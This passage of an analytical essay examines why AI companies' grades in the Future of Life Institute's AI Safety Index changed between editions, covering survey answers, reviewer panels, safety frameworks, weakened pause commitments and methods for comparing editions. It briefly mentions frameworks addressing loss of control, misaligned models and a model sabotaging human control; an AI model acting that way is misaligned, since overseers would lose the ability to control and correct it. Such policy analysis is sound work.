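| Risk Assessment | D (1.18) to D+ | +0.12 to +0.51 | D (1.18) to D- | -0.48 to -0.19 |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.33) to D- | -0.63 to -0.34 | F (0.57) to F | -0.57 to +0.12 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.62) to C- | +0.08 to +0.37 | D+ (1.50) to D | -0.50 to -0.21 |
| Existential Safety | F (0.33) to F | -0.33 to +0.36 | F (0.40) to F | -0.40 to +0.29 |
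| Governance & Accountability | D (1.28) to D+ | +0.02 to +0.41 | D (1.20) to F | -1.20 to -0.51 |
| Information Sharing | D- (0.85) to D+ | +0.45 to +0.84 | C (2.20) to D | -1.20 to -0.91 |
| Overall score | 1.10 to 1.32 | +0.22 | 1.17 to 0.65 | -0.52 |

Meta's largest gain was probably in Information Sharing. If the survey counted for a tenth of the domain and Meta's mark on it rose from an F to an A+, its domain score would have risen by 0.43 points to 1.28, just short of a D+. The survey could therefore explain between half and nearly all of the gain, though these assumptions are generous given how little the survey seems to have counted toward Anthropic's score.

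Meta completed the survey after the Future of Life Institute recommended it in Winter 2025, in a list of ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Reviewers also noted that Meta was taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, although they still criticized its weak disclosure record and its hostility to safety regulation.

The survey seems to have helped Meta's governance score by giving reviewers enough detail to call the quality of its whistleblowing policy reasonable. But Meta's non-disparagement agreement counted against the company, and the score may have risen by as little as 0.02 points.

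Reviewers attributed most of Meta's other changes to its conduct, citing its additional evaluations, more detailed safety framework and record on children's safety. Meta's survey answers may also have helped it get credit for the evaluations and the framework, since the survey includes questions on external testing and safety practices.

Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing together account for between 0.24 and 0.40 points of xAI's 0.52-point overall fall. If the survey made up a tenth of Information Sharing, going from an A+ to an F on it would have lowered xAI's score in that domain by 0.43 points, less than half of the actual drop. The survey would need at least a fifth of the domain's weight to explain the whole drop, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result.

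Reviewers' reasons in this domain concerned xAI's conduct. They called the company "largely silent on most policy questions", apart from Elon Musk's personal support for a California bill, and saw a gap between what Musk said about AI risk and what the company did. Yet in Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute had cited Musk's frequent statements about extreme risks as one of xAI's strengths. Reviewers may have stopped giving the company credit for those statements.

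xAI's silence could explain more of its fall in governance. In Winter 2025, it had no public whistleblowing policy either, but it told FLI who was responsible for the policy, how independent its investigations were, and how it protected employees from retaliation. It gave no such answers in 2026. If reviewers then gave it an F on all three whistleblowing indicators, equal weighting would produce an F for the domain unless they thought its company structure deserved a B or better.

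In its commentary on governance, FLI reports no new misconduct by xAI and says only that the weaker companies' grades depended largely on a lack of evidence. FLI had already published xAI's earlier survey answers, but its methodology section doesn't say whether it reused them. However, Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F in this domain, and neither had changed whether it answered the survey, so xAI might have received an F even if it had submitted new answers.

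Some of the criticism in other domains was also about missing information. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and the survey asks about safety teams. Other complaints were unrelated to the survey. Reviewers found gaps in xAI's dangerous-capability tests and no clear authority for decisions under its safety framework.

They also cited reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce child sexual abuse material. This is among the gravest findings in the edition, but it could hardly change xAI's grades, because the company already had an F in Current Harms, with a score of 0.57. Even a drop to zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1 points.

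Under equal weighting, the survey could account for up to about 0.14 points of Meta's 0.22-point rise and 0.27 of xAI's 0.52-point fall, counting only governance and Information Sharing. These upper limits assume that the survey caused the entire governance change at both companies, and that reviewers moved each company all the way between an F and an A+ on the survey indicator.

### Information Sharing at the other companies

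The other companies provide a further check, because each answered the survey either for both editions or for neither. FLI also kept the same ten indicators in Information Sharing, but all eight companies graded in both editions got a different letter grade there.

| Company | Answered in Winter 2025 | Answered in Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
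| Meta | no | yes | D- (0.85) | D+ | +0.45 to +0.84 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C (2.28) | B- | +0.42 to +0.71 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | B (3.00) | B- | -0.30 to -0.01 |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | A- (3.74) | B+ | -0.44 to -0.05 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D+ (1.54) | D | -0.54 to -0.25 |
| Z.ai | yes | yes | C- (1.92) | D | -0.92 to -0.63 |
| DeepSeek | no | no | C- (1.74) | D- | -1.04 to -0.75 |
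| xAI | yes | no | C (2.20) | D | -1.20 to -0.91 |

Meta's grade probably rose the most and xAI's fell the most, as expected if survey participation affects grades. But Google DeepMind's grade may have risen as much as Meta's, and DeepSeek's may have fallen as much as xAI's. Changes of this size occur without any change in survey participation.

Google DeepMind's gain is the hardest to explain by its conduct. The Future of Life Institute reported that the company disclosed neither its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) nor a specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers also called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Nothing in the commentary explains a better grade, so a change in the domain's reviewers, or in how they weighed lobbying, seems more likely than a change at the company.

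The reviewers' commentary fits OpenAI's lower grade better than Anthropic's. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill, reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and being connected to a political fundraising group. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a behavior specification, and reviewers generally approved of its policy work. Its grade fell from an A- to a B+, but the drop may have been as small as 0.05 points and needs no special explanation.

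### Legal background in the grading sheets

FLI also changes the information it gives reviewers about the rules companies must follow. In Summer 2025, it included short notes on Chinese regulation in the grading sheets, including one on the requirement that public AI services in China pass a government-supervised security assessment and register their algorithms. In Winter 2025, it added a general introduction to Chinese rules and a summary for each domain.

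The introduction covers binding national laws, local laws, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. FLI explained that Chinese companies often follow voluntary standards and prepare early for draft rules, so a lack of public promises may partly reflect how Chinese regulation works. If reviewers had previously mistaken the lack of promises for a lack of concern about safety, higher grades for Chinese companies in Winter 2025 partly corrected earlier grades rather than showing progress.

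The legal summaries gave reviewers much better reasons to raise grades in some domains than in others. Reviewers praised China's rules on watermarking and incident reporting, but for Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute told them that China had no binding national rules on frontier risks. A Shenzhen law required advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it didn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The legal summary therefore doesn't explain well why Chinese companies got higher Risk Assessment grades that winter.

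The same background can also count against a company. In Summer 2026, FLI kept the Chinese summaries but wrote that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It also reported the criticism that relying entirely on government guidance for existential safety was "complete passivity". Reviewers had apparently become less willing to treat legal compliance as an achievement.

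FLI also matches each domain to the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and, since Summer 2026, of American state laws, some of which had not yet taken effect. It describes these comparisons as context, not as a grading standard. They may still make reviewers stricter, because a voluntary practice looks less impressive once a law requires it.

FLI leaves each reviewer to decide how to treat legally required measures fairly. A reviewer who gives Chinese companies credit for watermarks required by law should presumably also give American companies credit for safety measures required by state law. If reviewers follow different rules, or change their minds between editions, grades can change even if no company changes what it does.

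### Evidence from outside organizations

Some of the evidence comes from organizations that do their own research on AI companies. The most important for Safety Frameworks is SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used SaferAI's assessment of companies' frameworks, and the panel applied its own weights to it. In Winter 2025, FLI said that SaferAI had contributed the indicators and that the reviewers did all the scoring. By Summer 2026, SaferAI was also providing the evidence behind its own ratings.

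A finished assessment can influence a grade more than the raw evidence does. A reviewer who sees that specialists rated a framework poorly may hesitate to give it a good grade. FLI's descriptions are too brief to show how much the reviewers' material changed, but a change in that material could explain some of the changes in Safety Frameworks grades.

For Existential Safety, FLI uses a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He last updated the list on September 15, 2025, so FLI had to find later research itself. That period was less than two months for the Winter 2025 edition, but more than eight months for Summer 2026. FLI also had to find research by companies that the list didn't cover. If FLI includes more or fewer papers than Stein-Perlman would have, a company's research record could look stronger or weaker than before.

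The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in the AI industry who want to report risks, helps FLI assess the quality of whistleblowing policies. FLI's 2025 reports credit OAISIS, which is probably the same group under an earlier name, since FLI describes both in the same words. The assessment requires a policy or at least a description of one, so companies with unpublished policies have another reason to answer the survey. In Summer 2026, even the best companies scored at or near zero on later parts of the whistleblowing process, such as standards for investigations.

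### Claims that FLI cannot check

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has acknowledged in each of its last three reports that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. In Summer 2026 it wrote that it "must assume official reports are truthful", and called this a significant limitation given the high stakes. The problem affects published documents as well as survey answers, but unpublished policies are especially hard to check. For example, when xAI told FLI in 2025 that it protected employees who raised concerns, outsiders had no policy to check the answer against.

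Some evidence doesn't depend on a company's word. Outside organizations can run benchmarks on a model, and journalists can uncover practices that a company hasn't disclosed. Reviewers also compare whistleblowing policies with what has happened to employees, and in Summer 2026 they found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies. Reviewers can make this comparison only if an employee speaks out or a dispute becomes public. FLI publishes the survey answers in full, so employees can at least see what their company has claimed and contradict it.

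## What companies did between editions and whether grades followed

Safety Frameworks is the easiest of the six domains for checking whether grades follow conduct. Companies publish their frameworks, usually with a version number and date, so anyone can see whether a framework changed before its grade did. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also used the same four indicators for this domain since Summer 2025. Over the three editions since then, Anthropic's grade has risen from C to C+ to B-. Yet in Summer 2026 one reviewer accused Anthropic of undermining safety frameworks across the industry by retreating from its own.

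### What a framework is and what reviewers look for

Companies mostly write their safety frameworks, their published plans for handling severe risks, as if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and sets out the safeguards it will add if a model has it. In a pause commitment, the strictest rule of this kind, a company agrees to stop developing or releasing a model it can't make safe enough. The Seoul commitments of 2024 include one, under which signatories should not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below limits set in advance.

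The four indicators come from SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. In the Summer 2026 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute explains them roughly as follows.

- Risk Identification: whether the company covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones through open-ended testing, and works out how a model could lead to harm.
- Risk Analysis & Evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept and turns this into measurable tripwires, each with a matching safeguard.
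- Risk Treatment: whether it protects models against theft and misuse, gives positive evidence that they are safe, and keeps monitoring them.
- Risk Governance: who is responsible for the risk, who can challenge a decision, whether anyone audits the company, and what it discloses.

Most frameworks are weak on the second indicator. A tripwire has to be something a company can measure in a model before anyone gets hurt, but companies mostly describe their tripwires in words, so readers can't tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. Several companies do put a number on the harm they want to prevent, but that number can't serve as a tripwire because the harm can be counted only after it happens. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, xAI more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, and OpenAI thousands of people killed or gravely injured or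 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

FLI divides the evidence for the domain into 13 rows, six of them in Risk Governance. It also gives reviewers a scale on which a B is for a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight, a C for a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, a D for a vague one, and an F for no credible framework. None of these descriptions covers how firmly a company has bound itself to its own rules, although a reviewer could count that under accountability.

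### Six documents and the grades that followed

The Future of Life Institute lists the latest version of each framework with its date. The table orders these documents by date and shows the first edition of the index whose grades could have reflected each one.

| Date | Document | First edition that could count it | Fuller or stricter | Looser or missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Summer 2025 | Safeguards for each capability level | OpenAI may adjust safeguards in light of competitors | C in Summer 2025 |
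| July 14, 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Winter 2025 | Thresholds and risk modeling | Unclear decision-making authority | D+ to D+ |
| August 20, 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Winter 2025 | Final text after a draft | Nobody named to make decisions | D+ to D+ |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (version 3.2 on April 29) | Summer 2026 | Regular risk reports, outside reviews | Pause now depends on competitors | C+ to B- |
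| April 7, 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Summer 2026 | Loss of control, named officers | Weaker pause commitment | D+ to C- |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Summer 2026 | Manipulation, misalignment, internal use | Pause commitment effectively void | C+ to C |

The early 2026 date for Anthropic is approximate. The company had set goals in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, by February 19.

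OpenAI had already published its document when FLI first used these indicators, so there is no earlier grade for comparison. After the other five revisions, the grade rose twice, fell once and stayed the same twice. The two unchanged grades, Meta's and xAI's, are a little surprising because FLI praised both companies in Winter 2025 for having "formalized and published" their frameworks. Both already had a D+ for what they had shown before. In the summer, FLI had described xAI's framework as a draft and told the company to bring it up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Meta's score did rise after its July 2025 revision, but only from about 1.5 to 1.62.

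### Grades that moved without a new document

Some companies published nothing new between two editions, so they are a useful control group. If their grades changed, something other than the text of a framework was the cause.

| Company | Framework | Summer to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same text since April 2025 | C to C+, up at least 0.25 | C+ to C+ |
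| xAI | Same text since August 2025 | New text, so no control | D+ to D, down 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Z.ai | None published | F to D-, up at least 0.70 | D- to D- |
| DeepSeek | None published | F to F, up 0.55 | F to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | – | F to D- |

All three controls rose in Winter 2025. A likely reason is that the group of reviewers was larger. Anthropic rose from a C to a C+ in the same edition, a gain of 0.50 points, which is about as much as DeepSeek gained with no framework. FLI's list of Anthropic's progress that winter includes the company survey, whistleblowing and support for regulation, but not its framework. The first half of Anthropic's climb is therefore poor evidence that its framework had improved.

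OpenAI has a better claim than the others to have earned its higher winter grade. Between the two editions, it released GPT-5 and applied its framework to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that the reasoning version had reached the "High" capability level, and the company then compiled a report on its safeguards, which outside testers had attacked at length. A framework deserves more trust once a company has visibly followed it. But the domain is supposed to evaluate published frameworks, and FLI didn't cite OpenAI's use of its framework as a reason for the higher grade.

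Z.ai had told FLI that it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency, which is relevant to governance. But it still hadn't published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

In Summer 2026 the controls' grades no longer moved together. xAI's fell, Alibaba Cloud's rose, and the other three companies kept the same letter grades. A panel that had become stricter or more lenient about every framework would not have produced this pattern, so the grade changes at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in that edition are more likely to be related to their new documents.

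Alibaba Cloud's rise shows that reviewers can depart from the scale. The company has no framework, which should mean an F, but FLI explains that it and Z.ai received slightly better grades because they have dedicated safety teams. In the evidence for this domain, FLI describes Z.ai's team, which has at least ten technical staff, but marks the same row as not applicable for Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers must have learned of Alibaba Cloud's team from another domain or from their own knowledge. They also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing general safety pledges, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference".

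Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but has no framework, received an F. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair criticism of some of the Index's indicators, but it is a weak excuse for having no framework, because Meta's framework covers open-weight releases too and requires safeguards to withstand realistic attempts to retrain the model.

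xAI's fall is the clearest case of a worse grade for an unchanged text. Reviewers complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority, no audit and no oversight body, and that its thresholds were "effectively non-binding". All of this was just as true in Winter 2025, when the Future of Life Institute advised the company to assign responsibilities and define procedures for acting on warning signs. xAI is also one of the few companies with numerical thresholds, for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control. It doesn't connect them to any particular safeguard, however, and it allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks found by a benchmark.

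xAI's grade could have fallen without xAI weakening its framework. The later grade, a D, may be more accurate, since it fits quite well with FLI's description of a vague framework with poorly defined governance. Reviewers may also have lost patience with a company that had ignored their advice, or missed the details it had given in earlier survey answers.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported as a key finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. In OpenAI's case, the institute objected to a clause in the Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, it publicly acknowledges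 the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'.

The clause was already in version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, dated April 15, 2025. That was more than two months before the evidence cut-off for the Summer 2025 edition, so reviewers could have marked it down then. Instead, the Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI that summer for having "outlined a more robust risk management approach in its safety framework". With the text unchanged, OpenAI's grade rose from C to C+, then stayed at C+ when a reviewer finally described the clause as a rollback.

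The reviewer was right that OpenAI had loosened an earlier commitment. But OpenAI did so more than a year before the edition in which FLI reported it, so the change can't explain any shift in OpenAI's grades since Summer 2025. Neither can the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which is also in the April 2025 text. FLI advised OpenAI to remove this power, but not in either 2025 edition.

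Anthropic's retreat in early 2026 may have drawn reviewers' attention to similar wording elsewhere. That would be a good reason to reread OpenAI's framework, but readers of the key finding could easily think that four companies had backed down within the previous few months. Axios reported the weakened commitments without saying when each company changed its position.

OpenAI's framework also still requires the company to halt development at the "Critical" capability level, the higher of its two levels, until it can sufficiently reduce the risks. "Weakened" is therefore a fairer word than "voided" in OpenAI's case.

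### What Anthropic added and what it gave up

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. With version 3.0 and the documents around it, it expanded its framework a great deal.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. Each report must describe how the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, review past decisions, and disclose any missed goals. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. At least one external reviewer must assess a nearly unredacted version of a report if it covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who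 receive these complaints doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy.

A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, covers hacking and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its definition of catastrophic harm matches the one in California law, which requires large developers to publish a framework. Legislation probably prompted some of the improvement in Anthropic's and other companies' documents. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU.

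Anthropic loosened its framework in three main ways. The first concerns pausing, where a reviewer described the old position as a commitment to a unilateral pause and the new one as mere "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. In deciding whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic can now rely partly on what it calls marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to the risk that competitors' models already pose. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. That makes the exception harder to use, but Anthropic could still go ahead with a model whose risk, taken on its own, is too high.

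Anthropic also separated what it promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments are less ambitious. It promises to keep or improve its current protections against dangerous weapons that already exist. Its main promise about the danger that a model sabotages human control is to investigate the problem and share what it finds.

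Finally, Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with public goals. One, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and marked it completed on October 6. The goal was specific and demanding, and Anthropic met it early. But a goal binds a company less than a commitment does. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and it can change a goal as long as it records the change.

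### How the grade could rise after the retreat

A reviewer has to combine all of this into one letter. Suppose that an invented reviewer gives equal weight to four things: how detailed the framework is, how clear its thresholds are, whether outsiders audit the company, and how firm its commitments are. The reviewer first gives the company a B, a C, a D and an A on these. The company then improves its detail to an A and its audits to a B, but its firmness falls to a C:

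before: (3.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 4.0) / 4 = 2.50, a C+

after: (4.0 + 2.0 + 3.0 + 2.0) / 4 = 2.75, a B-

The grade goes up even though the mark for firmness drops by two full letters. With these marks, the grade would have gone down only if firmness had carried more than a third of the weight.

The reviewers' comments fit this pattern. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised its definitions, risk tiers, threat modeling, responsible officer and outside reviews. In the grading sheet, FLI called the annual third-party review a positive change from the previous policy. Clearer thresholds probably didn't contribute much to the grade, since FLI advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. None of the 13 rows of evidence is specifically about how firm a company's commitments are. FLI describes Anthropic's move away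 from hard commitments under "Culture" and the marginal-risk rule mainly under monitoring and transparency.

Reviewers also disagreed with one another, or at least stressed different things. In its key findings, FLI attributes the claim that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers". In the chapter on the domain, it attributes the same words to one reviewer. If six people marked Anthropic and this one lowered the grade by a full letter, the other five would have needed to raise theirs by only a single step, such as from a B- to a B, to outweigh it:

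(5 × 0.3 - 1.0) / 6 = +0.08

That would have been enough to raise the grade, because Anthropic's score in the domain was about 2.65 in Winter 2025 and a B- begins at 2.7. The score rose by between about 0.05 and 0.34 points in Summer 2026, so reviewers' opinions may have hardly changed despite the better grade. It is plausible that the additions and the retreat nearly cancelled out, and that the score happened to end up just above the cutoff for a B-.

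Whether firmness should count for more depends on what one thinks a framework is for. If it is mainly for organizing risk management and showing it to outsiders, Anthropic's is better than before and a B- is fair. If it is meant to make a company stop even when stopping would hurt its business, the conditions under which the company can go ahead matter more than anything else in the document. FLI leans toward the latter view in its explanation of the second indicator, which calls for clear tripwires so that companies don't make ad hoc decisions under pressure. Pressure from a competitor is surely the most common kind. A reviewer who took that explanation seriously could well have given Anthropic a lower grade than in the winter.

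### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In early June 2026, a few months after changing its policy, Anthropic called for a way to slow down or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. But it warned that a slowdown by one company could leave the world less safe overall if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The marginal-risk rule in its policy rests on similar reasoning. If other companies' models create a danger anyway, holding back a comparable model removes little of it.

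The argument is strongest when competitors' models are at least as capable. It is much weaker when a company's model can do dangerous things that no other model can, because withholding that model delays the danger. Anthropic was arguably in that position in 2026 with Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

Reviewers also raised an objection that applied to all the developers. If every company relaxes its rules whenever its competitors don't follow similar ones, each can cite the others as justification, and standards can fall everywhere without any company breaking its own framework. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this a "collective race to the bottom". OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than others limits the problem but doesn't solve it, since the least careful company still sets the level that the rest have to beat. FLI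 also pointed out that the companies' calls for a coordinated pause don't specify what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, made the criticism more strongly on the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 web page. He wrote that companies had once committed to release systems only with safety measures appropriate to the systems' capabilities, but were now planning to release them even if this was demonstrably unsafe.

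Anthropic's later conduct doesn't fit that description very well. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was to last six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

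Within a year of giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, Anthropic held back a release on its own. The old commitment would still matter, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, it applies to releasing models rather than developing them, and Amodei can end it when he likes. But the delay shows that a company may do more or less than its framework says. It came too late for the Summer 2026 edition, and the next edition may not reflect it in this domain either, because reviewers are supposed to grade the published framework.

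### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's grade more clearly followed its conduct, rising from a D+ to a C-. For cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, its April 2026 framework describes the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent and sorts models into three risk levels. It sets numerical benchmark results for some cyber risks. Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer approves releases and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. Meta also promises a report on the risks and safeguards of each new frontier model.

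Reviewers praised the threat modeling, and FLI listed the extra detail as progress. Reviewers also criticized Meta because it disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, described no audit, and did not say its board had any power over releases. A C- roughly fits FLI's scale for a framework like this. The gain was modest, though, and Meta's survey answers may have contributed to it.

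Meta's grade rose, but its conduct did not improve in every respect. Like Anthropic, it published a fuller framework with a weaker pause commitment, and FLI accuses it and three other companies of backing away from a pause.

Google DeepMind did roughly the same, but its grade fell to a C in Summer 2026 after rising to a C+ in Winter 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still praised it for covering manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. FLI dates only the latest version, so some of this coverage may be older than April 2026. Google DeepMind also sets an early-warning threshold slightly below each critical capability level. Reviewers liked that it matches those levels to security standards from RAND, a research organization.

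Their complaints were mostly about governance. No particular person or body has the final say on whether to release a model, no executive is responsible for risk, and the framework doesn't provide for audits. This may be partly a step backward, because version 2.0 named several councils that could review and approve Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous capability, while version 3.1 refers more vaguely to "the appropriate governance function".

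Governance could explain why three companies with fuller frameworks and weaker pause commitments got different results. Anthropic and Meta named the people responsible, and Anthropic added outside reviews, while Google DeepMind did neither. Nearly half the rows of evidence are about governance, so reviewers had good reason to weigh it heavily. Three cases are far too few to be confident, though, and Google DeepMind's score may have dropped only slightly if its winter score was just above the grade boundary.

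Grades did not clearly follow changes in companies' pause commitments. Of the four companies that FLI criticized for weakening these commitments, two rose in Summer 2026, one kept its letter grade and one fell. xAI, the only other company with a framework, also fell, though FLI didn't accuse it of weakening a pause commitment. To find out whether companies have become more or less willing to pause, readers have to look at the reviewers' comments or the frameworks.

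### SaferAI's ratings as a check

SaferAI also rates companies' frameworks, so readers can compare its ratings with FLI's grades. FLI featured SaferAI's Risk Management Ratings in the same newsletter as the Summer 2025 edition, and SaferAI updated its analysis in July 2026, when the latest edition came out. The two sets of ratings therefore cover nearly the same year.

If SaferAI's indicators and FLI's grades both show a company improving, this adds less support than two separate assessments normally would, because SaferAI also supplies some of the evidence that FLI's reviewers use. If SaferAI omits something from that evidence or interprets a company's framework generously, the company could score higher on both. FLI's reviewers assign their own grades, so the two can still disagree, but the shared evidence makes agreement more likely.

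Disagreement between SaferAI and FLI would be more informative, because they share so much of their evidence. xAI would make a good test. If SaferAI's rating of xAI's August 2025 framework has stayed the same while FLI's grade has fallen, FLI's reviewers probably changed how they marked it. If SaferAI also lowered its rating of the same text, the standard for a good framework has probably risen more generally, perhaps because new laws and other companies' fuller documents have made xAI's look thinner. For Anthropic, it would help to know whether SaferAI subtracts anything for the weaker pause commitment. A rating that scores each part of a framework separately could show that the framework became more detailed but less firm, whereas FLI's single letter grade combines the two changes.

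## How two editions could be put on the same scale

Google DeepMind's overall score rose from 1.76 in Summer 2025 to 2.08 in Winter 2025. Between the two editions, the company expanded its safety framework and answered the company survey for the first time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also changed the indicators, enlarged the review panel and compiled a new evidence file. Statisticians who compare exam results or country rankings across years have methods for separating the effects of such changes, and FLI could use some of them with data it already holds.

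### A formula for a change in grade

For one company in one edition, the overall score is

*S* = (1/6) × Σ<sub>*d*</sub> [ (1/*n*<sub>*d*</sub>) × Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *m*<sub>*rd*</sub> ]

Here *m*<sub>*rd*</sub> is the mark that reviewer *r* gives the company in domain *d*, and *n*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of reviewers who mark that domain. The part in square brackets is the domain score. Each mark depends on four things:

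*m*<sub>*rd*</sub> = *q*<sub>*d*</sub>(conduct, evidence, indicators) - *s*<sub>*rd*</sub>

The term *q*<sub>*d*</sub> is the mark a typical reviewer would give based on the evidence FLI has collected about the company's conduct under that edition's indicators. The term *s*<sub>*rd*</sub> is the reviewer's severity, positive for a strict reviewer and negative for a lenient one. This is a simplification, because reviewers also weigh indicators differently, and a stricter panel can't lower the score of a company that already has an F from every reviewer.

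Between two editions, then, roughly:

change in score = effect of conduct + effect of evidence + effect of indicators - change in average severity

For Google DeepMind, the left side is 0.32 and nothing on the right side is public. The scorecard would look the same if better conduct accounted for all 0.32 points, if conduct stayed the same and the panel became 0.32 points more lenient, or if conduct got worse by 0.10 points and the panel became 0.42 points more lenient.

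Adding more companies doesn't solve this. If the evidence and indicators had no effect, and severity changed by the same amount for all seven companies graded in both editions, there would be seven known score changes and eight unknowns, one for each company's conduct and one for severity. Adding 0.1 to severity and to every conduct effect in any solution would give another solution that fits the same scores. An eighth company would add one known change and one unknown. To separate the causes, FLI needs another kind of information, such as marks for a case that it knows has not changed.

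The effects can also overlap. Suppose that an invented company signs the EU's code of practice between two editions, that FLI makes signing it an indicator in the second, and that the company's domain score under each combination would be:

| | Old indicators | New indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Old conduct | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| New conduct | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The published score rises from 2.0 (top left) to 2.2 (bottom right). Under the old indicators, signing the code added nothing to the score, so the new indicators caused the whole rise of 0.2. Under the new indicators, signing raised the score by 0.4, and the change of indicators lowered it by 0.2. Both accounts are correct, so anyone who splits a change into causes has to say which edition's indicators they are using.

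### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it isolates | Main assumption | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the old evidence with the new indicators | Changes in conduct and evidence | Reviewers can ignore what they learned later | Old grading sheets are public, but the new marks don't exist |
| Compare only reviewers who served in both editions | The change without the effect of newcomers and leavers | Each reviewer kept the same standard | FLI holds the marks but doesn't publish them |
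| Have every panel mark the same example companies | The change in the panel's severity | Reviewers treat invented companies like real ones | Nobody has it yet |
| Subtract the average shift of the common companies | How a company moved relative to the others | Measurement changes affected every company equally | Published scores |

The fullest way to compare two editions would be to have the later panel regrade the earlier evidence. Google DeepMind scored 1.76 in the summer edition and 2.08 in the winter edition. Suppose the winter panel had also graded the summer evidence under the winter indicators and given it 1.95. The rise from 1.76 to 1.95 would come from the change in grading, because the evidence was the same, and the remaining 0.13 points would come from new conduct and new evidence. Outsiders could assemble the summer evidence from the published grading sheets, but only the winter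 reviewers could grade it on their own scale.

FLI would need to fill some gaps in the summer file. It could easily look up which companies had joined the Seoul commitments by June 2025. The Center for AI Safety would have to run its benchmarks on the older models, if they were still available. The Superintelligence Statement is harder to handle because it dates from October 2025, too late for any company to have endorsed it before the summer edition. FLI says that the winter reviewers acknowledged the endorsement by Z.ai's leadership. If every company got an F for the statement in the regraded summer file, Z.ai would appear to have improved, so it would be better to leave the statement out of both editions.

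Hindsight is a more general problem. A reviewer who knows about the Adam Raine lawsuit may mark OpenAI's June 2025 evidence more harshly than anyone did at the time.

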